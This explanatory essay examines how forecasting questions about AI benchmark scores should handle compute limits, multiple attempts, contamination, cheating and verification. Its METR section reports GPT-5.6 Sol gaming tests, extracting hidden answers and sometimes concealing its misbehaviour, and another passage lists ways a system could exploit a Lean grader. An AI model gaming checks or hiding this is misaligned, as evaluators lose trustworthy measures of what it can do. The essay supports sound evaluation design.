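Some questions set no compute limit. Manifold's *Top FrontierMath score in 2025?* allows systems to run for a week or more, but requires "realistic deployment constraints", which its author explains as nothing that AI experts would consider cheating. A rule like this is easy to apply because nobody has to find out what a run cost. But it doesn't settle how many answers the system may submit, so a resolver would have to decide whether experts consider pass@32 cheating.

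A question that compares AI systems with people may limit their time, but a developer with enough chips can get around a limit on clock time by running many attempts in parallel. Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve an score of 1.5 or higher* (2025) accepts any time budget between 8 and 32 hours on RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning tasks from METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. If a system makes 128 attempts of 30 minutes each, all at once, they take half an hour on the clock but 64 hours in total. METR reports results by total time, so the resolver should probably add the attempts together, which would put them over the limit.

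A fixed budget in tokens or money also covers parallel attempts. Tokens are easier for the harness to count, but a large model uses more computation per token than a small one, so equal token budgets don't mean equal computation. A budget in money makes different models easier to compare, but the result then depends on the developer's prices, and the same run can become eligible after a price cut.

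The remaining option is to cap the system's costs at what a human would earn for the same work. The cap then ranges from a few dollars for a task that takes minutes to thousands for one that takes weeks. It can also be set higher than human pay. The definition of artificial general intelligence in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) allows a system to cost up to five times as much as equivalent human labour. Any such rule needs estimates of what the system cost and what people would have charged, and usually neither figure is public.

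### Which AI systems count in the AI Digest survey?

The AI Digest survey includes a wage cap in a longer clause headed "Which AI systems count?", which Manifold reproduces in its versions of the survey questions. Under this clause, any AI system counts if it operates within realistic deployment constraints and has no unfair advantage over the people in the human baseline. The system may use tools, scaffolds and any other technique that improves a model's performance while it answers, subject to two conditions.

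The system must not have a systematic unfair advantage over those people, such as internet access or an automatic grader that marks several of its outputs, when people don't have the same help. Its compute for a task must also cost no more than the wages of a human who completes the task to the same level. If there is evidence that contamination substantially raised a score, the organisers adjust or disqualify it. The clause's rules on pass@k differ by benchmark.

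The survey accepts pass@k on RE-Bench, where each task has a measure that people can see as they work, such as how fast a program runs or how large a model's prediction error is. According to Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7*, automatically selecting the best attempt is therefore not clearly an unfair advantage, since a human engineer can also try several versions and keep the highest-scoring one.

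The best result at the end of 2024 came from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made 128 thirty-minute attempts at each task. It scored 0.61 on a scale where 0 is the starting code and 1 is an expert's reference solution. Binksmith and colleagues accepted the score because they estimated its cost at $1,300, below their $1,500 estimate for a median engineer's eight-hour attempt, including chip rental. The engineer's attempt scored 0.66. The margin was small, and they acknowledged that hiring stronger engineers for one long attempt might be cheaper, which would lower the cap. An older version of the same Claude model cost $1,500 and scored only 0.39, so it would have failed on these figures.

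The number of attempts also affects human scores. METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report* draws on 71 attempts by 61 experts and uses score@k, the best score from k runs. The highest human figure in the survey materials, 1.27, is the best of eight attempts, while the 90th percentile of single attempts is 1.22. Manifold's *Will AI outperform the best human expert on machine learning R&D?* requires a score above 1.27 for a Yes. A system that scored 1.25 would therefore fall short, even though it would beat about nine in ten single human attempts. According to Epoch AI, the survey's final figure for 2025 was 1.13, from a test on only five of the seven tasks.

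The survey does not accept pass@k scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from Python projects. Hidden unit tests (small programs that check whether code behaves correctly) determine whether a system has fixed each problem. An engineer fixing a bug at work doesn't normally have those tests, so if the evaluator runs them on five different fixes and keeps any that passes, the system gets information that the engineer lacks. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st* gives this as the reason for the rule.

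OpenAI announced a score of 71.7% for its model o3, but Binksmith and colleagues refused to count it because, by their account, it was pass@5. Their ruling would have decided the result if the question had closed at the end of 2024, because the next best score was 62% and Manifold's bands divide at 70%. By the end of 2025 the best score was 80.9%, so the ruling no longer affected the result, but it may have mattered to the forecasts. Epoch AI's review lists 71.7% as the starting point for people who answered after the o3 announcement, and some of them cited 72% in their reasoning. They were extrapolating from a score that didn't count in the survey, which could be one reason the median forecast of 88% was too high.

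Under the ban on pass@5, a system may still write five fixes if it submits only one. The official SWE-bench leaderboard includes systems that make several attempts and review them. Such a system can write its own tests and compare the results before submitting a fix.

### How much of o3's 25% on FrontierMath should count?

The hardest case for the wage cap was o3's score of about 25% on FrontierMath, which OpenAI announced in December 2024 without saying what the run had cost. In the comments on Manifold's version of the survey question, trader Eric Neyman asked how the question would resolve if it closed at the end of that month. OpenAI's chart had a darker section reaching about 8%, and Neyman guessed that the question would resolve to the 5–10% band.

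The organisers replied that they would first ask Epoch AI and OpenAI for more information. If that failed, their low-confidence guess was 16%, which they reached by comparing the cost of o3 with the cost of mathematicians at two scores.

The organisers based their estimate for o3 on a tweet by an Epoch employee indicating that OpenAI's spending on FrontierMath was of a similar order of magnitude to its spending on the ARC-AGI visual puzzles. On those puzzles, o3 had cost about $20 per task on a low setting and $3,500 on a high one. The organisers guessed that the 8% score on FrontierMath had cost $20 per problem, and that the 25% score had cost $10,000 per problem because the problems were harder. They guessed that people could solve 8% of the problems with a budget of $200 per problem, or about four hours of a graduate student's time, and 25% with $1,000 per problem, or about three days.

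On these figures, o3 cost a tenth as much as people at a score of 8% and ten times as much at 25%. To find the score at which the costs were equal, the organisers assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of cost. Let t be the fraction of the way from 8% to 25%. The cost per problem is then 20 × 500^t dollars for o3 and 200 × 5^t for people. These are equal when 100^t = 10, so t = 1/2 and the score is 16.5%, at a cost of about $450 per problem. The organisers reported the score as roughly 16%.

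They soon decided that the employee who wrote the tweet had probably meant that the total costs were similar. FrontierMath has more problems than the ARC-AGI test, so each problem would cost less. They also dropped the adjustment for harder problems. The new estimates for o3 were $7 per problem at 8% and $1,200 at 25%, which are about equal to ARC-AGI's totals of $2,000 and $350,000 divided by 290 problems. The human estimates stayed the same.

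| | Cost per problem at 8% | Cost per problem at 25% | Score where o3 costs as much as people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | $200 | $1,000 | |
| o3, first estimate | $20 | $10,000 | about 16% |
| o3, revised estimate | $7 | $1,200 | about 24% |

Manifold's question had separate bands for 10–20% and 20–30%, so the interpretation of a single tweet would have determined which traders won. Binksmith and colleagues later listed o3 at 24% and marked the figure as unconfirmed because the cost was uncertain.

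The 24% is an estimate of what o3 would have scored on a smaller budget, not a test result, and most of the inputs to the estimate were unknown. OpenAI hadn't disclosed what it spent, or whether the 8% and 25% corresponded to the low and high settings on ARC-AGI. The human costs weren't measurements, and nobody had shown that scores rise with the logarithm of cost between the two points. The organisers also didn't know how o3 had combined its attempts. Eli Lifland, who according to AI Futures Project was in charge of the survey's resolution decisions, thought a majority vote would be acceptable within the cost cap, because people can also try several techniques before they answer.

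The result also depends on the guesses about human costs. With the revised figures for o3, halving both human costs would lower the answer from 24% to about 21%. If solving 25% of the problems cost people $1,500 each instead of $1,000, o3 would be under the cap and its full score would count. The full score would also count if the cap were five times human cost. The organisers never had to use the ruling, because the survey resolved on a later score of 40.7% that Epoch AI itself had measured.

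The organisers of the 2026 survey specified how to calculate the human cost. According to Manifold, the resolver ranks the problems by what people would charge to solve them, then selects enough of the cheapest to match the system's score. The allowance is the total cost of the selected problems plus, for each problem the system failed to solve, the cost of the most expensive selected problem. Extra expenses such as chip rental count towards both the human and system costs.

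Suppose ten problems would cost people $100, $200, $300 and so on up to $1,000. If a system solves four, it may spend $3,400, which is $1,000 for the cheapest four problems plus $400 for each of the six failures. If it solves only two, it may spend $1,900. A run that cost $2,500 would count with four correct answers but not with two. The procedure makes the human side of the comparison more consistent, but someone still has to estimate the prices and find out what the system spent. It also doesn't specify whether a run over the limit counts for nothing or gets a lower, interpolated score, as with o3.

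### GPT-6 Astra's results on FrontierMath Erdős

In the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark, the evaluator sets and records the budget. A system has to prove or disprove 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, writing its proofs in the formal language Lean. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports results for five models under Epoch's default limits of one attempt, $300 and 72 hours per conjecture. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and the other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Astra's two solutions cost $218 and $247.

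Even with a fixed budget, the count of solutions needed a correction. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the harness used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half Astra's. Attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had really cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated every cost and removed a third solution, a disproof of Erdős problem 1, because it had cost $405. They couldn't correct for any effect the pricing error had on Astra's behaviour. Astra could check its remaining budget as it worked, and when it had spent $300, the tool still showed about $140 left. It might have worked differently if the tool had shown the correct balance.

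Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent settings. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once. The total cost was more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says the five solutions are not a benchmark score, because the budgets and settings varied and Astra had more attempts at some problems than at others.

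| Erdős problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

Astra's chance of success varied greatly from problem to problem, as GPT-5's did on the easier tiers. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt, but it solved none of 56 other conjectures in two to five completed attempts at each. Repeated attempts made a difference only for the few problems it solved on some attempts and not others. The cost of a solution also varied between attempts at the same problem. A limit of $100 would have stopped four of the six successful attempts at problem 74, so a low budget can make a system look less reliable than it is.

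Suppose a question resolves Yes if an AI system solves at least 4% of the conjectures. Under the benchmark's own rule, Astra's two solutions give 2.9%, so the answer is No. With no limit on attempts or spending, the five solutions give 7.4%, so the answer is Yes. With a limit of 24 hours per attempt but any number of attempts, problems 74, 126 and 548 would count, giving 4.4%, just enough for a Yes.

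Under the AI Digest's wage cap, the question would probably also resolve Yes. The $220,000 comes to about $3,200 for each of the 68 conjectures, which would pay for about 65 hours of work on each at the $50 an hour the organisers assumed for a graduate student. Mathematicians have worked on most of these problems for decades, so 65 hours each seems far too little for a person to solve even the easiest five. It would also be hard to object to multiple attempts, because human mathematicians can use Lean too and a proof either passes its check or doesn't.

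### Should a question limit compute at all?

The argument for setting no limit is that it shows what is possible. Mathematicians need only one valid disproof of problem 1, and one that costs $1,384 settles the conjecture as well as one that costs $405. If a question is about whether AI can solve a problem of this kind at all, a $300 cap could make it resolve No even after AI has solved one at a higher cost. Without a cap, the resolver also doesn't have to guess at costs that developers keep private.

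A score reported without its cost or the number of attempts can mean very little. Adamczewski and Bloom complain that announcements of AI solutions to open problems often give "a numerator without a denominator", because outsiders don't learn how many problems the developer tried. A developer with enough money could also reach a threshold mainly by paying for more attempts, and forecasters would have little way to predict that.

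A cap on attempts and compute makes a score a better guide to what people can use the system for, because someone with a new problem has a limited budget and usually no answer key. Epoch AI recommends the single-run score to anyone who wants to use GPT-5 on problems like those in FrontierMath. By the same reasoning, it describes AI breakthroughs on important open problems as real but still fairly uncommon, given a success rate of about 3% at $300 per problem.

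A limit on submitted answers serves a different purpose from a limit on spending and is easier to defend. If a system would have no answer key in real use, pass@k gives it credit for answers it couldn't have picked out, however cheap the attempts were. Even a question about what is possible should exclude that credit. Whether to limit spending as well depends on whether the question is about capability or practical use. For practical use, a fixed budget that the benchmark operator enforces is usually safest, because the operator can measure what each run cost.

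The wage cap better fits the question of whether AI can compete with human experts. It works well when someone has measured both costs, as on RE-Bench, or when the costs are so far apart that rough guesses are enough, as with the Erdős problems. With o3, the estimates were close together and mostly guesswork. A question writer who expects such a case could name in advance the cost figures to use if the developer publishes none.

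## What if the system already had the answers, or cheated?

Limits on attempts and compute are useful only if the system worked out its own answers. It may have learned them in training, or its developer may have had the answer key. A system can also look up a solution during the test or exploit a flaw in the grading software. Question writers often cover all four cases in one sentence about contamination or cheating, but each case needs different evidence, and sometimes only the developer has it.

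### What would prove it?

The best way to find out whether test problems were in a model's training data is to search that data, but usually only the developer can do this. Outsiders must rely on indirect tests, such as rebuilding the benchmark with less familiar items. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Memorisation could explain much of the drop, although the new version may also be harder.

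Outsiders can also compare a model's training cut-off with the date when a problem was last known to be unsolved. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the FrontierMath Erdős conjectures were all still open in August 2026, so a model whose training data ends before then can't have learned a solution. This test relies on the developer to report the cut-off date correctly.

A contract or public statement can prove that a developer had access to the problems. It is much harder to prove that the developer used them to improve a model, because the evidence is in the developer's training records.

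If a system may have found a solution online, whoever ran the test has a log of its searches, which should show what it read. It can still be unclear how much the system took from a page. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before. It had apparently found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Epoch credited the model with the solution because its rules allow systems to look up papers. In FrontierMath Erdős, systems have no internet access and get an offline collection of 476,000 papers from 2022 or earlier, so they can't look up a newly published solution.

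Evidence that a system exploited the grader comes from the transcript of the run and the code the system wrote. The evaluator has to distinguish an exploit from a valid method that the problem's author didn't expect. For example, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each solved a Tier 4 problem written by the mathematician Jay Pantone, using numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. Epoch AI reports that both solutions were valid.

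A well-designed grader can also prevent many exploits. In Lean, a system could try to assume the conjecture as an axiom, redefine a term to make the conjecture trivial, or prove an easier theorem that looks similar. For FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch uses a proof checker called Comparator, which compares the submission with a trusted copy of the statement and its definitions. It permits only Lean's three standard axioms and rechecks the whole proof in a separate environment that the system can't alter.

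### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

OpenAI commissioned Epoch AI to write the 300 problems that became Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath, and it owns them. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch may test any model on these problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 but didn't disclose OpenAI's involvement until around the o3 announcement that December. It explained who owned the problems and who had access to them even later. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about the arrangement.

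When Epoch tested GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI had the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them. Its staff could in principle have solved some of the other 53. The Tier 4 holdout set offers more protection because OpenAI had neither the statements nor the solutions for its 20 problems.

In a holdout comparison, the evaluator scores the model separately on problems whose solutions the developer has and problems whose solutions the developer lacks. A model that had memorised solutions should do better on the first set. The table gives the results for three OpenAI models.

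| Model and problems | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch holds out the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (two runs combined) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the held-out problems, which is the opposite of what memorised solutions would produce. Epoch AI found no evidence of overfitting (tuning a model so closely to known problems that it does worse on new ones) in GPT-5.2 Pro's result. On Tiers 1 to 3, however, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. Epoch AI found that neither this gap nor the model's Tier 4 gap was statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain both.

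That doesn't rule out a moderate effect. With only 53 held-out problems, the 10-point gap on Tiers 1 to 3 has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the true advantage on problems with known solutions could be anywhere from zero to 25 points. If the whole gap came from memorised solutions, GPT-5.4 Pro's score without them would be about 42% instead of the 50% that Epoch reported, and a question with a threshold of 45% would resolve differently.

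The two sets may also differ in difficulty. If the 20 held-out Tier 4 problems are easier, GPT-5.2 Pro's higher score on them could hide the benefit of a few memorised solutions to OpenAI's 28. Testing a model whose developer has access to neither set would help to check this. If that model also scored 18% on the 28 and 50% on the 20, as GPT-5.2 Pro did, difficulty would explain the whole gap. If it scored only 5% on the 28 but still 50% on the 20, GPT-5.2 Pro's extra success on the 28 would look more suspicious.

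A holdout comparison also can't detect an advantage that applies equally to both sets. A developer could use the problems it owns to choose between training methods, or write similar exercises for its models. Epoch's staff have described a verbal agreement that OpenAI won't train on the problems, but it isn't clear whether the agreement covers these uses. OpenAI has said it didn't use FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3, but outsiders can't check this.

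Holdout sets can also become less secure with use, because testing a model on its developer's servers sends the problem statements there. For data security, Epoch AI ran the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 on another company's servers.

Results from other developers make OpenAI's access seem less important. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected version of Tier 4, compared with about 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch used the same scaffold for both. This shows that a developer can get a very high score without OpenAI's access, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI's own scores didn't benefit from that access.

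Memorisation also becomes a weaker explanation as scores approach 100%. GPT-6 Astra's reported 97.6% on Tier 4 matches solving 40 of the 41 private problems in the corrected version. If the run included all 41, Astra failed on at most one held-out problem, so it must have solved nearly all the held-out problems without having seen their solutions.

### Had someone already solved the Erdős problem?

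A question about unsolved problems can still be contaminated. A problem's solution may already exist in a paper that the people who list it as unsolved haven't read, and that solution could leak.

This happened in October 2025 with Erdős problem 339, which GPT-5 "solved" by finding that mathematicians had done so about 20 years earlier. The mathematician Mark Sellke then said that GPT-5 had identified solutions to ten Erdős problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, announced that it had solved ten "previously unsolved" ones. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called Weil's claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". Slashdot quotes Bloom's explanation that "open" on his website means only that he is unaware of a paper with a solution. GPT-5 had found such papers. Weil deleted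 his post.

The difference between Sellke's wording and Weil's would also matter in a forecasting question. Problem 339 could resolve a question as Yes if it asked whether AI would find a solution to a problem listed as open, but wouldn't count if the question required the problem to be previously unsolved. A resolver who accepted any credible report might have resolved even the second question as Yes because of Weil's post.

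Problem 339 is at one end of a spectrum that Adamczewski and Bloom describe. At this end, the literature already contains the solution and the system merely reproduces it. Towards the other end, the system applies known results and techniques or combines them in a new way, which can be legitimate research-level mathematics. In between, an existing result may supply most of the solution, leaving the system only a short final step.

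When Epoch AI released its benchmark of open problems, it listed caveats it might later attach to an AI solution. One is that the solution relies on an overlooked result, which *FrontierMath* says would make it much weaker evidence of AI progress. Epoch sees no need for a caveat if the system adapts known results in new ways, because much of mathematics works like that.

Solutions are often hard to place on this spectrum, partly because finding an earlier paper doesn't prove that the system copied it. Neel Somani used an AI system to solve Erdős problem 281 with an argument from ergodic theory, a branch of mathematics that studies long-run behaviour. Someone then noticed that an old theorem, credited to a Professor Rogers, led to a much more direct solution. The theorem is rarely cited and doesn't seem to be available online, so the system probably hadn't seen it. A solution can also be hard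 to place because a search may miss an earlier one.

Even experts who have all the relevant papers may disagree about how much of a proof is new. Most proofs use existing ideas, and Adamczewski and Bloom note that even a famous problem may need only a small change to a known method. A proof that passes Lean's checks is correct, but the checks don't measure its originality. When GPT-6 Astra disproved Erdős problem 74 six times, Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression was that the six disproofs contained three distinct arguments, but they cautioned that a proper opinion would take time.

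A question that requires a "novel" proof may therefore still be undecided on its resolution date. The resolver can more easily check whether anyone had published a complete solution before the system produced its own. For Problem 339, someone clearly had. Problem 281 is harder, because the resolver would have to decide whether Rogers' theorem amounts to a complete solution.

### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

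In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which the result changed more than twentyfold depending on how cheating was treated. METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon on software tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains this as the time people would need for tasks that the AI system completes half the time. It doesn't measure how long the system can work without stopping.

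METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested on the same type of harness.

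METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the system cheated. It also calculated the time horizon with those attempts removed and with them counted as successes. The last column of the table shows how a question that requires a time horizon of at least 24 hours for a Yes would resolve under each figure.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | At least 24 hours? |
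|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given | Yes |

The way an evaluator counts cheating can greatly change a model's estimated time horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length, with four honest successes, three honest failures and three cheating attempts. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator discards those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the first rate is below 50%, so the estimated time horizon could be shorter or longer than these tasks, depending on the rule. The effect on GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate was especially large because discarding its cheating attempts left METR with no data on several informative long tasks.

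Each of the three treatments can bias the score. Marking the attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with an ability it didn't demonstrate. Discarding it removes the most evidence from the tasks on which the model cheated most.

If the question asked for METR's estimate without specifying the treatment, No would be the better resolution, because METR's standard method gives 11.3 hours. Questions normally resolve on the point estimate, so the fact that its confidence interval reaches 40 hours would be a weak argument for Yes. The interval around 71 hours also crosses the 24-hour threshold, since its lower end is below 24. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and it regards results beyond 270 hours as far outside the range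 its tasks can measure reliably. If the criteria required a robust measurement, none of the figures would justify a Yes.

These figures depend on how much cheating METR detected. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, which outsiders don't normally see. But METR noted that the model sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, so some cheating may have gone undetected. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information.

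### Do contamination clauses cover these cases?

The AI Digest survey's contamination clause lets the organisers adjust or disqualify a score. Manifold's question on a FrontierMath score above 85% before 2027 excludes "obvious cheating", such as training on the test set, at its author's discretion. For FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch AI proposes to filter out problems solved before a model's training cut-off and compare models on the rest. Question writers could adopt the same rule.

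| | Adjust or disqualify | No "obvious cheating" | Training cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the training data | covered, with evidence of a substantial effect | covered, if obvious | covers solutions published before the cut-off |
| Developer had access to the test | not covered by itself | probably not covered by itself | not covered |
| Solution found online during the test | probably covered | the author decides | not covered |
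| System exploited the grader | unclear, since this isn't contamination | covered, if someone detects it | not covered |

The AI Digest's clause lets a score stand unless someone finds evidence against it. This favours developers that keep their training data private, but excluding every score that might be contaminated would leave few to count. Binksmith and colleagues noted OpenAI's access to FrontierMath beside their question but still listed o3's result as the best so far, so access alone evidently wasn't enough to exclude a score.

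The word "adjust" could also cause disputes. An obvious adjustment on FrontierMath would be to count only the held-out problems. That would lower GPT-5.4 Pro's score on Tiers 1 to 3 from 50% to 42%, but raise its Tier 4 score from 38% to 55%. Contamination can't make a score too low, so the Tier 4 increase would have more to do with chance or the difficulty of the problems. A question writer who wants to rely on the held-out problems should say so before anyone knows whether that will raise or lower the score.

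A rule against "obvious cheating" is more flexible. It probably covers a stolen answer key or an exploited grader, even though the author's only example concerns training data. But it gives traders little guidance on less obvious cases. For example, OpenAI could use its FrontierMath problems to choose between training methods without training on the problems themselves, and reasonable authors might disagree about whether that is cheating.

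The cut-off rule is the most precise of the three, and it can change a score considerably. If a future model learned GPT-6 Astra's five solutions to the Erdős conjectures in training, reproduced all five and solved nothing else, it would score 5 out of 68 (7.4%) without the rule and 0 out of 63 with it. But the rule doesn't protect private tests such as FrontierMath's tiers, where a developer may have the solutions long before anyone publishes them. It also doesn't stop a system from searching the web for newer solutions, so Epoch needs the separate ban on internet access.

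None of these clauses specifies how to score a system that cheated on only some of the problems. Suppose a system gets 261 of 290 problems right (90%), but 20 of those answers came from exploiting the grader. Marking the 20 as wrong gives 83.1%, while removing them from the test gives 89.3%. With a threshold of 85%, the question resolves No under the first method and Yes under the second. A resolver could also disqualify the whole run. For a question about what a system has demonstrated, marking the exploited answers as wrong seems best, because a system then can't raise its score by cheating on the problems that are hardest for it.

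## Whose score counts as verified?

A ban on cheating or extra attempts achieves little unless someone checks that the developer followed it. Question writers therefore have to decide whose report of a score to accept. A strict standard excludes more inflated scores, but it also delays genuine ones, which may not count if the required body confirms them a week after the deadline.

### From a developer's announcement to an independent test

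Under the loosest standard, whatever the developer announces counts. Some questions can't be resolved any other way. In its 2025 survey, AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks from its own models, which only OpenAI could do. A benchmark score accepted on this basis could be an honest mistake, inflated by a flattering choice of scaffold or problems, or, at worst, made up. This standard also misses scores that developers don't announce. Some respondents expected companies to withhold high Cybench scores, because such scores suggest that a model could help with cyberattacks. Epoch AI thinks they overestimated this reluctance, which may be one reason the median forecast was too low.

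A rule that asks for "credible reports" can still accept an article that repeats a company's figure without testing it. The rule excludes rumours and hoaxes, and it lets the resolver wait to see how experts react, but it wouldn't reliably exclude a claim like Kevin Weil's about the ten Erdős problems. True results count almost as quickly as they do under the loosest standard.

Requiring the benchmark operator to acknowledge the score involves someone who knows the test. Epoch, for example, would probably notice if a developer had used an old subset of FrontierMath. But an operator can acknowledge a score without having seen the system's answers, so it may not know about extra attempts or human help. The operator also has no duty to comment before a question's deadline, so a correct score may not count if the operator doesn't acknowledge it in time.

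If the operator has to run the test itself, the developer can't choose the harness, leave out difficult problems or report only the best of several runs. Technical faults can still distort the score, as Gemini 3 Pro's failed connections did, and the operator's standard settings may not produce a system's best score. The operator also can't confirm the score of a system it hasn't tested. The survey's final figure of 1.13 on RE-Bench came from Gemini 3 Pro, and Epoch AI considers it plausible that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 would have scored higher if anyone had evaluated them. The operator may never get to test a company's unreleased model.

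The strictest standard adds a second test by another organisation. This can catch faults in the operator's software, but it is rarely possible on a private benchmark, because the operator may not be free to share the problems. A system may also miss the threshold on the second test by chance. A system with a 60% chance of reaching the threshold in any one run has only a 36% chance of reaching it twice in two independent runs. A question writer who wants a second test should say whether the second score must also reach the threshold or only come within a few points of the first.

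For most questions about private benchmarks, the operator's own score seems the best choice, as long as the criteria allow the operator a few weeks after the deadline to test the latest systems. On a public benchmark with simple scoring, using a developer's score is less risky because anyone can repeat the test.

### OpenAI's 32% on FrontierMath

In early 2025, Manifold had a market, based on the AI Digest survey, on the best FrontierMath score of the year. When OpenAI announced a score of 32% for o3-mini, Manifold settled the market on the band above 30% and opened another with finer bands for high scores.

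In the comments on the new market, bens asked why the old one had already resolved. Its criteria named AI Digest as the resolution source, not OpenAI or Epoch AI. Bayesian defended the decision to resolve it and thought AI Digest should accept the 32%, but didn't know whether it had. Bayesian conceded that if AI Digest refused, Manifold would probably have to reverse the resolution.

Bens couldn't see why anyone would take a company's internal figures seriously, since developers have a strong incentive to look good. Bens said they could report only the benchmarks on which their models do well, interpret ambiguous scores generously, or reconstruct a private test and train on it. Bayesian replied that developers report some benchmarks with every new reasoning model, which leaves less room for selection. Bayesian's best reply was that training on a reconstructed test would also raise the model's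 score in Epoch's runs, so it gives no reason to prefer Epoch's figure. Bayesian was about 95% sure that the 32% was real.

During the argument, Epoch happened to publish its comparison of GPQA scores, in which most developers' figures agreed closely with its own. This didn't persuade bens, who argued that developers are less likely to cheat on GPQA than on other tests because it is so easy to run and check. Bens thought the comparison would miss about 90% of the ways they could cheat, and noted that Epoch also linked to benchmarks on which the figures differed markedly.

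The comparison counts against the suspicion that developers make up their scores. It is weaker evidence about FrontierMath, where outsiders can't repeat the test and the scaffold makes more difference. For o3, OpenAI announced about 25%, while the highest score in Epoch's runs was 18.7%. A gap that size could decide a question whose answer bands are five or ten points wide.

The survey resolved at 40.7%, a score from Epoch's own evaluations, so the old market would have ended in the band above 30% anyway. Settling it early was still risky, because Manifold would have paid the wrong traders if the best score in Epoch's runs had reached only 28% by December and AI Digest had relied on those runs.

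The survey took its starting figure for o3 from OpenAI, with a small reduction for cost, and its final figure from Epoch. The gain over the year was about 16 points measured from OpenAI's 25%, but 22 points measured from Epoch's 18.7%. A forecaster who correctly predicted the rise in Epoch's scores and added it to OpenAI's figure would have overshot by about six points.

Bayesian later faced the same choice on their own Manifold question, *What will be true of the SOTA AI on the FrontierMath benchmark*, about the properties of the state-of-the-art (SOTA) system at the end of 2025. In November, Bayesian wasn't sure whether to use Epoch's evaluation, which had a weaker scaffold, or the highest reported score. If the top system differed between the two, Bayesian planned to have someone uninvolved guess which was really the best. The question resolved on 1 January with OpenAI as the developer.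 The option "Over 1T parameters" resolved N/A, presumably because the model's size wasn't public.

### Which company has the best AI model?

Polymarket's questions about the "best AI model" avoid self-reported scores by using a public leaderboard called Arena. Visitors to the site type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena has no answer key, so it calculates each model's score from these votes.

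Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of June?*, which had a trading volume of about $5 million, resolves to the company whose model is first on Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern Time on 30 June 2026. If the site is down at noon, the market stays open until the first check after the site is back up.

The criteria also require style control, a statistical adjustment for features such as the length and formatting of an answer, to be off. Voters may prefer long, neatly formatted answers whatever they contain, so the adjustment estimates how the models would compare if their answers looked alike. Polymarket's *Which company has top AI model end of June? (Style Control On)* uses the same leaderboard, day and hour but applies the adjustment.

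Suppose two companies lead the leaderboard at noon with these scores:

| | Style control off | Style control on |
|---|---|---|
| Company A's model | 1,508 | 1,489 |
| Company B's model | 1,501 | 1,496 |

If the ranks follow the scores, the first question resolves to Company A and the second to Company B. Company A's model wins more votes, but more of its advantage comes from style. Both resolutions are correct, and a trader who bet on A in the first market and B in the second would win both bets.

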